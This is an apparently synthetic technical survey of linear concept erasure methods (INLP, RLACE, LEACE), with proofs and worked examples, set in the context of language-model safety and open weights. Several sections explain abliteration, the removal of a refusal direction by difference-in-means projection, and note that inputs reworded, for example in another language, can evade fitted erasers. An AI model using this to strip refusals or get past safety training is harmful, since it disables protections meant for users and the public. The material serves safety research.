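# Linear concept erasure and the robustness of safety features in language models

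## Background: concepts inside language models and what erasing one means

Linear concept erasure is a family of methods for editing the internal numbers of a neural network so that no simple classifier can detect a chosen property of the input, such as whether a biography describes a woman or whether a request is harmful. Researchers first built these methods to keep protected attributes out of automated decisions and to study what networks compute. The methods now also matter for language model safety because developers want to control a model's dangerous knowledge and its refusal of dangerous requests, both of which depend on those internal numbers. It is much less clear how useful such an edit is once a model's parameters are public and anyone can change them.

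### Representations and directions

A language model splits its input into short pieces of text called tokens and computes a long list of numbers for each one. The list at a given stage of the computation is called a representation. It can be pictured as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers, usually thousands.

The computation runs through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind today's main language models, each layer has two parts: an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which transforms what is already at each position. Neither part overwrites the list. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, each part computes a vector and adds it to the current one. The representation at layer $\ell$ is therefore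 a running total,

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector for the token, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the contributions of the attention and feed-forward parts of layer $k$. Researchers call this total the residual stream. The addition has a consequence for erasure. Whatever an early layer writes stays available until something cancels it, and an edit at one layer does not bind the layers above, which may add the concept back from other positions or from traces that the edit missed.

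In work on erasure, a concept is a labelled property of inputs, such as "this request is harmful" or "this word is a noun". Barez and colleagues define the term more broadly and allow for concepts that have no natural human description. Erasure methods need labelled examples, so they cannot remove such concepts.

Much of the field assumes that many concepts lie along directions in the space of representations. The idea became popular through work on word vectors. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace it to a 2013 finding that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so adding one fixed vector to a male word's vector gives roughly the vector for its female counterpart. Later work found similar structure in large language models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory,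 describes a "truth direction" along which a simple classifier separates true from false statements across many topics. Researchers have also added such vectors to a model's representations while it runs and seen its behaviour shift accordingly, which is stronger evidence than a classifier's success.

The assumption has a weak form, on which some concepts lie along directions, and a strong form, on which all of them do. The strong form is false. Language models place the days of the week around a circle, for instance, and deleting one direction leaves the circle's other coordinate intact. Even the weak form depends on how one words the concept. Lee and colleagues recount a study of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers told white stones from black ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the researchers relabelled the same stones as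 "mine" and "yours". According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), directions can also drift from layer to layer and are rarely at perfect right angles to each other, so changing one concept tends to disturb others. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right. Anyone erasing concepts therefore has to check, for each concept and each layer, whether a direction captures the concept.

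### Probes, means and projections

The usual check is a probe, a classifier trained to predict a concept from representations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a cutoff. A nonlinear probe uses a more flexible function, typically a small neural network.

For example, suppose representations had only two entries, with harmful requests scattered around the point (4, 5) and harmless ones around (1, 1). The difference in means is the arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one, (3, 4), which has length 5. Shrunk to length 1, it becomes (0.6, 0.8). A point's projection onto this direction is 0.6 times its first coordinate plus 0.8 times its second. The harmful average has a projection of 6.4 and the harmless average 1.4, so a cutoff halfway between them, at 3.9, gives a usable linear probe.

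Direction removal takes each point and subtracts its component along the arrow. The harmful average becomes (4, 5) − 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12). The harmless average becomes (1, 1) − 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8), which is also (0.16, −0.12). The two averages are now the same, and all the points lie on one line at right angles to the arrow.

If the harmful and harmless groups have the same average after the edit, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess under any of the usual (convex) training losses. A nonlinear probe can still tell the groups apart if, for example, the harmless points lie close to the shared average and the harmful points lie far from it on both sides, because it can measure distance from the average. The edit also removes anything else that varied along the deleted direction, which can lower the model's utility, meaning its performance on ordinary tasks.

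Erasure of this kind began as a remedy for bias. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) credits Bolukbasi and colleagues with pioneering it in 2016, when they used differences such as "he" minus "she" to find a gender subspace in word vectors, then removed that component from words that should be neutral. Gonen and Goldberg argued in 2019 that such edits only hid the bias, which remained deeply ingrained in the vectors. In response, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues proposed a method in *Null It Out* (2020) that trains a linear probe to detect the concept, deletes the direction the probe uses, and repeats until no linear probe succeeds. They found that gender occupied dozens to hundreds of directions. Interpretability researchers adopted the same tools to test whether a model relies on a concept, by deleting the concept and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

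### Refusal training, fine-tuning and open weights

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model will continue almost any prompt. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it on more data to adapt its behaviour. Refusal training is fine-tuning on requests that the model should decline. For example, *PsychoSafe* (2026), a project on refusals for people in distress, used 7,019 training examples, each pairing a user's prompt with a human-written response and, where available, a machine-written reasoning trace. Training then adjusts the model to make those responses more probable, one token at a time, with the same kind of objective used for any other text.

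The instructions to human raters in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) define refusal to include answers that look helpful but withhold the core information. Many refusals are much more uniform. Of 144 bare refusals that *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected from OpenAI's GPT-4o, 72% were identical, while newer models give more varied and reasoned ones. An experiment that counts refusals by searching for stock phrases will therefore miss more of them in newer models.

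Refusal training changes when a model's knowledge appears in its answers, but it can leave that knowledge in place. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) advise developers to estimate the resulting "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They cite evidence that the gap widens as models get larger.

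How much this matters depends on who has the weights, the parameters that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of access. At the lower levels, users can reach a model only through an app or a programming interface, though some providers let them fine-tune it on the provider's machines. At the higher levels, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them. Such a model is open-weight but usually not open-source, since the training data and code tend to stay private.

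A company that runs its own model can filter inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, and cut off those who abuse the service. It can also withdraw an update. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, learned from outside evaluation that the new version was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm, and restored the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over three million downloads a month, whose downloaded copies OpenAI cannot roll back.

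A provider loses all its controls over a model once it publishes the weights. A filter is separate software, so whoever runs the model can leave it out. Hosting sites can take down copies, which slows casual users, but other copies remain elsewhere. Developers can still control access before publication. Tse and colleagues describe how the Chinese developer Z.AI gave its GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then opened wider access, and released the weights last. They write that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies once the weights are out. Its effects are stored in the weights, which the people it is meant to stop can edit.

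### What "removed" can mean

Claims that a method has removed something from a model run together at least three different things.

In the weakest sense, erasing a concept means that a given class of probes cannot recover it from the model's vector representations. A nonlinear probe may still recover a concept that linear probes cannot.

A second claim is that the model no longer uses the concept. Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a concept is readable from whether later computation depends on it. A network may carry information that doesn't affect its output. *LEACE* (2023), the paper behind the best-known linear erasure formula, reports that linear probes read parts of speech best at the earlier layers of BERT, an older language model, but that erasing parts of speech damaged the model's predictions most at layer 11. A probe's failure to read a concept also doesn't show that the model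 can't use it, unless the probe is at least as flexible as the model. Linear probes are less flexible, because the layers of a transformer compute nonlinear functions. Researchers therefore test whether a model uses a concept by editing the representation and measuring how the model's behavior changes.

The third claim is that further training cannot quickly bring the behaviour back. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, make this precise as recovery time, the number of training updates before the model's error on the attacker's chosen data falls below a set threshold. Each recovery time applies to a particular attack, with its own data and settings, and a faster attack lowers it. Speed is the right thing to measure because permanent protection is probably impossible. Casper and colleagues hold that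 enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make the work onerous. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard withstands deliberate changes to the model's weights or internal states.

The first claim does not ensure the third, even in a strong form. Rosati and colleagues prove this with a constructed model whose representation is statistically independent of the concept, yet which recovers in a single update. Their example is artificial, but it rules out any general guarantee of slow recovery based on missing information alone.

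### Adversaries and aims

Researchers have tested erasure against three adversaries of very different strength. The linear probe is the weakest, and the only one they can stop completely with little computation, using a formula called LEACE. A nonlinear probe is much harder to stop. After Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of their method on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at recognising gender-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network's accuracy was still 85%.

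An attacker who holds the weights can train any probe, delete directions, add them back, or retrain the whole model. Most users lack these skills, but they may not need them. Tse and colleagues point out that a single capable team can strip a model's safeguards and republish the result for everyone else to download. Fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data has also eroded safety training, even without malicious intent.

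Developers may want to remove a dangerous feature, such as a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen more harmful, or to protect a safety feature, above all refusal. In the first case, the developer erases the feature and an attacker tries to recover it, so any trace left behind weakens the defence. In the second, the attacker does the erasing, often by removing a single "refusal direction" (a practice known as abliteration), and the developer wants the erasure to fail. The attack succeeds if the model answers the attacker's requests, even if the erasure is incomplete.

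Barez and colleagues caution that finding one direction that steers refusal does not show that refusal is represented nowhere else. A second copy elsewhere in the network would be a useful backup for someone trying to protect refusal, but if the goal is to delete knowledge of pathogens, a second copy would leave that knowledge in the model after the first is erased.

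## Proofs about linear probes: what linear erasure guarantees

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers moved from a procedure that usually prevented linear probes from detecting a concept to a formula that provably prevents any linear probe from detecting it, at least on the data used to fit the formula. The proof uses a simple fact about averages and makes the earlier methods seem indirect.

A small dataset is enough to compare the methods. Suppose half the inputs are harmful and half harmless, and each representation has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The harmful inputs average (1, 0) and the harmless ones (−1, 0). Over all inputs together, each number has variance 2 and the two have covariance 1, which means they tend to rise and fall together:

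$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the first number differs between the classes on average. The second is there to be damaged.

### Deleting directions one at a time

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), introduced in 2020, repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes the direction of the probe's weight vector from the data. The probe's score depends only on a point's component along that vector, so the probe then gives every point the same score. For a yes-or-no concept, each round removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues, who developed the method, counted a concept as linearly guarded once no linear classifier was more accurate than always guessing the most common class. Users had to choose the number of rounds.

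One round of INLP isn't enough to hide the concept on the small dataset. A least-squares probe has weights proportional to (2, −1). The second number has the same average in both classes, but it shares noise with the first, so subtracting some of it cancels some of that noise. Deleting the direction (2, −1) moves the class averages to (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4). These still differ, so a new probe can predict the class. The second round then hides the concept by deleting the only dimension left, which sends every point to (0, 0).

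*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* replaced the loop with a game, in a method called RLACE. An eraser chooses which directions to delete and a predictor chooses its weights, each trying to do well against the other:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}_k}\ \sum_{n}\ell\big(y_n,\ \theta^\top P x_n\big).$$

Here $x_n$ is a representation, $y_n$ its label, $\theta$ the predictor's weights and $\ell$ the loss. The set $\mathcal{P}_k$ contains the orthogonal projections that delete $k$ directions, moving each point to the nearest point in the space that remains. INLP optimizes only the predictor and deletes whatever direction it finds.

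When the loss is squared error, the game has an exact solution, which is for the eraser to delete the direction of the covariance between the representation and the label. For centred data this direction is $X^\top y$, whereas INLP's first round deletes $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$. In the example, these are (1, 0) and (2, −1). Deleting (1, 0) sends $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(0,x_2)$, which makes the class averages equal in one step and leaves the second coordinate unchanged.

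For classification losses such as logistic regression, the same paper used a search instead of a formula. Projections are hard to optimise over because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore searches a larger, convex set that contains all such averages, alternating gradient steps between the predictor and the eraser. On BERT representations of short biographies, a linear probe identified the subject's gender with 99.3% accuracy. Deleting one RLACE direction cut that to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender, while deleting INLP's first direction left gender accuracy at 99.0%. INLP had to delete about 100 directions to reduce it to chance, which also lowered a classifier's accuracy at predicting the subject's profession from 79.1% to 71.9%, compared with 78.9% after deleting one RLACE direction.

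These results change how to read the earlier finding that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions in word vectors, because that number counted the directions INLP had to delete. Removing one well-chosen direction was enough to hide gender from linear probes, though nonlinear probes could still recover it.

An even simpler choice of direction also works. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) deleted the difference in means in a single step, which they called mean projection. It hid gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less. INLP scored better on a test of stereotyped word associations, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues thought it unlikely that the extra rounds catch subtler bias, partly because most of INLP's effects appeared after linear probes had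 already failed.

By the end of 2022 there were one-step methods that worked in practice and an exact solution for squared error, but there was no proof that covered every loss someone might use to train a linear probe.

### Why equal averages stop every linear probe

*LEACE* supplied that proof in 2023. It concerns convex losses, those for which the loss at the average of two predictions is never more than the average of the two losses. Squared error, logistic loss and the hinge loss of support vector machines are all convex. Write $X$ for the representation and $Z$ for the label. The following conditions are equivalent:

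1. For every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.
2. Every class has the same average representation, so $\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=i]=\mathbb{E}[X]$ for each class $i$.
3. Every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with the label.

From here on, linear guardedness means the first condition, which concerns loss, whereas the 2020 definition concerned accuracy. The paper also gives an equivalent fairness condition, statistical parity, which requires every linear predictor to have the same average output for each class.

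The step from equal averages to useless probes is short. Take any linear predictor $\eta(x)=b+Vx$, where $V$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. Its expected loss satisfies

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\eta(X),Z)\big]
&=\mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\eta(X),Z)\mid Z\big]\Big]\\
&\ge \mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\mathbb{E}[\eta(X)\mid Z],\,Z\big)\Big]\\
&=\mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(b+V\,\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z],\,Z\big)\Big]\\
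&=\mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(b+V\,\mathbb{E}[X],\,Z\big)\Big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line computes the loss class by class. The second uses Jensen's inequality. The average of a convex function's values is at least its value at the average input, so replacing every prediction within a class by the class's average prediction cannot raise the loss. The third line uses the probe's linearity, which makes a class's average prediction equal to the prediction at its average representation. The last line uses the assumption that all classes have the same average representation.

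The remaining term is the loss of a predictor that outputs $b+V\mathbb{E}[X]$ for every input, so no linear predictor can do better than the best constant guess. The argument works for classes of any shape and in any number of dimensions, but only for linear predictors, because a nonlinear function's average over a class can differ from its value at the class average.

The converse shows that nothing weaker than equal averages will do. Consider logistic regression with two classes, a fraction $p$ of inputs having $Z=1$. Start from the best constant guess, with all weights at zero, and ask whether a small change in the weights would lower the loss. The gradient with respect to the weights is

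$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-Z)X\big]=p(1-p)\big(\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=0]-\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=1]\big).$$

If the averages differ, the left-hand side is not zero, and moving the weights in the opposite direction lowers the loss. It is also minus the covariance between $X$ and $Z$, so the covariance is zero exactly when the averages are equal. This covers conditions 2 and 3 together for two classes, and the paper proves the general case.

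For anyone designing an eraser, the theorem turns a contest against all possible linear probes into a single equation. Suppose the edit is $x\mapsto Px+b$. Covariance is linear, so the edited representation has covariance $P\Sigma_{XZ}$ with the label, where $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the original covariance. The edit guards the concept if and only if

$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ}=0.$$

Mean projection satisfies this equation, so it guards against linear probes trained with any convex loss. When the label has two values, RLACE's squared-error solution is the same edit and has the same guarantee. RLACE uses a gradient search to find a direction for logistic regression, but subtracting one class mean from the other would have given a direction that works.

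### Whiten, project, unwhiten

Many edits satisfy the equation, including the useless one that sends everything to zero. LEACE uses the one that changes the representation least, as measured by the average squared distance $\mathbb{E}\|PX-X\|^2$. For now, we assume that the data have mean zero and $\Sigma$ is invertible.

The derivation is easiest after whitening, a change of coordinates that makes all the numbers uncorrelated with variance 1. The whitening matrix is $W=\Sigma^{-1/2}$, and the whitened representation is $\tilde X=WX$. Any linear edit can be written as $PX=B\tilde X$ for some matrix $B$, and leaving $X$ alone corresponds to $B=W^{-1}$. Because $\tilde X$ has identity covariance, the cost of the edit becomes a plain sum of squared differences between matrix entries:

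$$\mathbb{E}\|PX-X\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|(B-W^{-1})\tilde X\|^2=\|B-W^{-1}\|_F^2.$$

The constraint is that $B$ must send $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, the whitened covariance with the label, to zero. The cheapest way to comply is to have $B$ agree with $W^{-1}$ on every direction at right angles to $W\Sigma_{XZ}$ and be zero on the directions that $W\Sigma_{XZ}$ spans. If $Q$ is the orthogonal projection onto those directions, then $B=W^{-1}(I-Q)$. Converting back and allowing for a nonzero average gives the LEACE formula:

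$$r(x)=x-W^{-1}QW\,\big(x-\mathbb{E}[X]\big).$$

Read from right to left, the formula centres the point, whitens it, finds the part that correlates with the label, unwhitens that part and subtracts it. When some directions have no variance, a pseudoinverse replaces $W^{-1}$. The paper also proves that the same edit is the smallest under every distance that comes from an inner product.

With a yes-or-no concept the formula collapses to something more readable. Let $\delta$ be the difference in means and $\mu$ the overall average. Then

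$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta.$$

The vector $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ in the numerator is the direction of the least-squares probe, the same direction INLP deletes in its first round. LEACE uses that probe to calculate how far to move each point, but moves the point along the difference in means.

In the small dataset, $\delta$ points along (1, 0) and $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ along (2, −1). The fraction multiplied by $\delta$ comes to $(x_1-\tfrac12x_2,\ 0)$, so LEACE sends $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_2/2,\ x_2)$. Both class averages go to (0, 0). The average squared change is

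$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_1-\tfrac12x_2)^2\big]=2-1+\tfrac12=1.5.$$

For example, the three steps move the point (2, 2) to (1, 2), as the short formula predicts. Whitening divides the component along the diagonal (1, 1), where the data have variance 3, by √3 and leaves the component along (1, −1), where they have variance 1, unchanged. This moves the point to (1.15, 1.15) and the harmful average from (1, 0) to (0.79, −0.21). Removing the point's component along the whitened average leaves (0.37, 1.37). Unwhitening multiplies the diagonal component by √3, which gives (1, 2).

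Orthogonal projection would have sent (2, 2) to (0, 2), twice as far as LEACE moves it. Several earlier papers relied on the fact that an orthogonal projection moves each point as little as possible, but this holds only when the destination is fixed, in this case as the vertical line $x_1=0$. The guardedness equation determines which direction the edit must flatten but not where the points must land. LEACE moves them to the sloping line $x_1=x_2/2$, which is closer to the data. It replaces the first coordinate, which is tied to the label, with half of the second, which is not tied to the label and gives the best linear guess at the first coordinate's original value. A projection like this, which moves points at a slant to the line they land on, is called oblique.

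The costs on the small dataset compare as follows.

| Edit | $(x_1,x_2)$ becomes | Average squared change | Equal class averages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | $\big(\tfrac{x_1+2x_2}{5},\ \tfrac{2x_1+4x_2}{5}\big)$ | 1.2 | No |
| INLP, two rounds | $(0,\ 0)$ | 4 | Yes |
| Orthogonal projection | $(0,\ x_2)$ | 2 | Yes |
| LEACE | $(x_2/2,\ x_2)$ | 1.5 | Yes |
| Subtracting each class's own average | $(x_1\mp1,\ x_2)$ | 1 | Yes |

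Oracle LEACE, shown in the last row, changes the representations less than LEACE does, but it needs the label of every input at the time of the edit, whereas LEACE needs labels only for fitting.

LEACE removes fewer dimensions than INLP, and the difference grows with the number of categories. When the concept was part of speech, with 18 categories, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's representations, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360. After INLP, a linear probe could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common category.

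However, oblique projections can lengthen a vector, as when LEACE sends (0, 2) to (1, 2). In early experiments that erased a concept at every layer, representations at some layers grew until the computation failed. Blending LEACE with the orthogonal projection whenever the edit would increase the total variance fixed this. The blend still linearly erases the concept, because any weighted average of two matrices that satisfy $P\Sigma_{XZ}=0$ satisfies it too.

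The LEACE formula takes little compute, so it is also useful for measurement. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure how far two concepts share directions by erasing one with LEACE and recording how much harder the other becomes to predict.

### When plain direction removal is the same thing

Most people who edit language models don't whiten anything. They use plain direction removal, where $s$ is the difference in means scaled to length 1:

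$$f(x)=x-(s^\top x)\,s.$$

Abliteration uses this edit to remove refusal. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, prove that the edit is the same as LEACE when the representations have zero mean and identity covariance. The whitening matrix is then the identity, and the centring step has no effect. The covariance between the representations and a yes-or-no label is a multiple of the difference in means, so $Q$ becomes $ss^\top$.

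Real representations rarely meet either condition, but neither is needed for guardedness. Deleting the difference in means makes the class averages equal whatever the covariance, so plain direction removal stops linear probes on its fitting data as completely as LEACE does. The covariance condition affects only collateral damage, and it is stricter than necessary, since LEACE's projection is already orthogonal when the difference in means lies along one of the data's principal axes. In the small dataset it doesn't, and the collateral damage is 2 with the orthogonal projection instead of 1.5 with LEACE.

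The centring condition is about a constant shift. In the previous section's example, harmful and harmless requests had average projections of 6.4 and 1.4. Plain removal sends both to 0, while LEACE would send both to the overall average, which is 3.9 if the groups are of equal size. The difference doesn't affect a linear probe, which can adjust its cutoff. But the model's later layers have fixed weights, and they may respond badly to inputs whose average has moved 3.9 units from where it was during training.

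Some practitioners remove only part of the component, multiplying the subtracted term by a strength $\beta$. Gaintseva and colleagues describe values between 0 and 1 as a lesser degree of erasure. This fairly describes what the model's later layers receive, since their weights do not change, but the edit erases nothing for a linear probe trained afterward. With $\beta=0.9$, the component along $s$ shrinks to a tenth of its size, and a new probe can compensate by multiplying its weight on that component by ten. The edit is invertible for any $\beta$ other than 1, and Ravfogel and colleagues noted in 2020 that an invertible transformation cannot protect any information from linear probes.

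These results help an attacker who wants to remove refusal. Anyone with the model's weights can compute a difference in means and erase that direction. The theorem then guarantees that no linear probe trained with a convex loss can detect the labelled concept at that point in the network, on the data used to compute the means. The theorem does not show whether the model will stop refusing; only experiments can.

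### Where the guarantee stops

Even on the fitting data, the theorem does not cover some linear classifiers, because it bounds convex losses, which do not include accuracy or ranking. Suppose an edit has left the representations on a line, with four harmful inputs at 1, 1, 1 and −3 and four harmless ones at −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both groups average 0, so the concept is linearly guarded. Logistic regression will settle on a weight of zero, because the outlier in each class offsets the other three points, but a cutoff at 0 still classifies six of the eight inputs correctly.

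The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Ranking the eight points by their position gives an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.5 for a useless score. The example can be made arbitrarily extreme. With 99 harmful points at 1 and one at −99, and 99 harmless points at −1 and one at 99, the two classes still have the same average, but the cutoff classifies 99% of the points correctly and the AUROC is 0.98.

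So LEACE does not meet the 2020 definition of guardedness, which required that no linear classifier be more accurate than guessing the majority class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about ranking, where a linear score can still be informative as measured by AUROC even when the class averages are equal. It adds that a linear probe fitted to optimality with a strictly convex loss outputs a constant on the fitting data, so its AUROC there is exactly 0.5. If a developer erases a concept, trains a logistic probe on the same data and reports chance performance, the result only confirms what the math already guarantees.

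It is unclear how much this matters in practice, since real representations may rarely have the lopsided outliers that the example needs. Tests with logistic regression can't settle the question, because logistic regression minimises a convex loss and will miss the cutoffs at issue. Settling it would require training linear probes directly for accuracy or ranking.

New data bring a second problem, since the averages that LEACE equalises are those of a sample. He and colleagues tested this with 85 pairs of facial attributes and four image models. The linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data in every case. On new faces, linear attackers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model. That is a small leak, but the leak depends on how much data went into the fit. In whitened coordinates, for a concept with a strong signal, the squared distance that remains between the true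 class averages is roughly

$$\frac{d-1}{n\,p(1-p)},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $n$ the number of fitting examples and $p$ the share with the concept. Adding dimensions makes it worse and adding examples makes it better. The strength of the original signal drops out.

He and colleagues convert this into a rough upper reference for AUROC, assuming bell-shaped classes and an attacker who knows the leftover direction. For a representation of 4,096 numbers, their expression gives about 0.82 with 10,000 balanced examples and about 0.54 with a million. A real attacker would have to estimate the direction and would do worse, but the comparison suggests that a few thousand labelled prompts are too few to fit an eraser that leaves little signal behind in a large model.

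Collecting more examples only helps if future inputs resemble them. Ravfogel and colleagues stated this assumption for INLP, writing that "there are no magic guarantees". The guarantee carries over to new inputs only if $P\Sigma_{XZ}=0$ still holds for them. For a yes-or-no concept, a fitted LEACE edit maps one direction to zero, the difference between the class means in the data it was fitted on. New inputs may have different variances, a different overall average or a different share of harmful requests, and the edit will still guard the concept as long as their difference in means points the same way. If that direction changes, the guarantee fails. Suppose the eraser from the small dataset is applied to new inputs whose class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). It maps these means to (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1), and a linear probe can separate them again.

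Such drift is accidental in the fairness problems that the methods came from, but it may be deliberate for a safety measure, because the person trying to get past the measure chooses the inputs. For example, a developer might fit an eraser on plainly worded harmful requests, and a user might then write in another language or present the request as part of a story. The theorem does not cover the new wording unless that wording happens to preserve the direction.

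The guarantee can also fail inside a group while holding for the whole. Ravfogel and colleagues gave the example of biographies that hide gender overall but reveal it among nurses, and they adjusted INLP to train each round's probe within a single profession. He and colleagues have now shown that for LEACE this is often unavoidable. Suppose requests fall into two topics, chemistry and everything else, and let $q$ be the share about chemistry. Let $c_1$ and $c_0$ be the covariance between representation and harmfulness within chemistry and outside it, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ the share of harmful requests in each, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ the average representations. The overall covariance splits into

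$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=(1-q)\,c_0+q\,c_1+q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

An eraser that guards harmfulness over all requests makes the left side zero. If chemistry requests are harmful more often than other requests, and the two topics still have different averages after the edit, the last term is nonzero. Then $c_0$ and $c_1$ cannot both be zero, so a linear probe that is given the topic can predict harmfulness within at least one topic.

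He and colleagues found this effect in chest X-rays, where the diagnosis was a collapsed lung and the concept to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube. In one test they fitted LEACE on the same embeddings they then attacked, so sampling error can't explain the result. A logistic attacker who knew the diagnosis still reached AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups. When they fitted a variant that equalises the averages within each group instead of overall, the AUROCs fell to 0.502 and 0.483.

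With the erasers fitted on other patients' X-rays, the variant also preserved more of the linear signal for the diagnosis. A linear probe detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.907 before erasure, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after the variant. But the variant leaves the chest tube linearly readable across the whole population, to the extent that the diagnosis predicts it. When the two labels are associated, no edit can at once guard the concept overall, guard it within every group and keep a linear signal for the diagnosis.

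## Proofs about nonlinear probes: what stronger erasure would require

LEACE equalises only the classes' averages, and a nonlinear probe can use any other difference between them.

Suppose a representation has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on 0, and the concept is the sign of $x_1x_2$. One class fills the top-right and bottom-left quarters of the plane, and the other fills the remaining two. Both classes average (0, 0), so the concept is already linearly guarded and LEACE leaves every point where it is. A probe that multiplies the two numbers still classifies every point correctly.

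Or suppose the representation is a single number $x$, normally distributed with mean 0 in both classes but with standard deviation 1 in one class and 2 in the other. LEACE again changes nothing. Values from the wide class tend to lie further from 0, so a probe can classify points by comparing $x^2$ with a threshold. The best threshold is $x^2=\tfrac{8}{3}\ln 2\approx 1.85$, where the two density curves cross. If the classes are equally common, this probe correctly classifies 83% of the narrow class and 50% of the wide one, or 66% overall, and no probe can do better. Real representations have thousands of numbers, though. With just ten independent numbers of this kind, a probe that compares the sum of their squares with a threshold is right 93% of the time.

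Matching the classes' variances and covariances would fix the example with two spreads, because bell curves with the same mean and variance are identical. But it would not fix the product example, where the classes would still fill different, though now overlapping, wedges of the plane.

### Independence and how to measure it

To stop every probe, the erased representation $R$ must be statistically independent of the label $Z$. This means that $R$ has the same distribution in every class:

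$$P(R\in A\mid Z=i)=P(R\in A)\quad\text{for every region } A \text{ and class } i.$$

If $R$ is independent of the concept, no probe, linear or nonlinear, can beat a constant guess. This includes probes trained for accuracy or ranking, which the linear theorem doesn't cover. Anything a later layer computes from $R$ alone is also independent of the concept.

The condition "from $R$ alone" matters in a transformer because attention can combine representations from different positions. In the product example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each independent of the concept. If a model stored $x_1$ at one token and $x_2$ at the next, no probe could detect the concept from either position alone, but an attention module could recover it by combining them. Independence therefore has to hold jointly for everything that the model or an attacker can access at once.

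*Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) states that two variables are independent exactly when no function of one correlates with any function of the other. Linear guardedness requires this only for linear functions of the representation. Nobody can check every function separately, but Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005) introduced the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which checks a very large family at once.

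HSIC starts from a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two points are. The Gaussian kernel, $k(x,x')=\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, gives 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Every kernel is also the dot product of two lists of features, $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$, and for the Gaussian kernel these lists are infinitely long. HSIC is the total squared covariance between the features of the representation and the features of the label:

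$$\mathrm{HSIC}(R,Z)=\big\|\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi(R),\psi(Z)\big)\big\|_{\mathrm{HS}}^2\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(KHLH).$$

In the estimate on the right, $K$ holds the similarity of every pair of representations in a sample of $n$, $L$ holds the similarity of every pair of labels, and $H$ subtracts averages.

If the kernel is linear, HSIC is just the sum of the squared entries of the ordinary covariance matrix, as *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) points out. LEACE sets that same matrix to zero. For a yes-or-no concept, where $L$ has a 1 for each pair with the same label and a 0 otherwise, HSIC has a form that resembles the linear theory:

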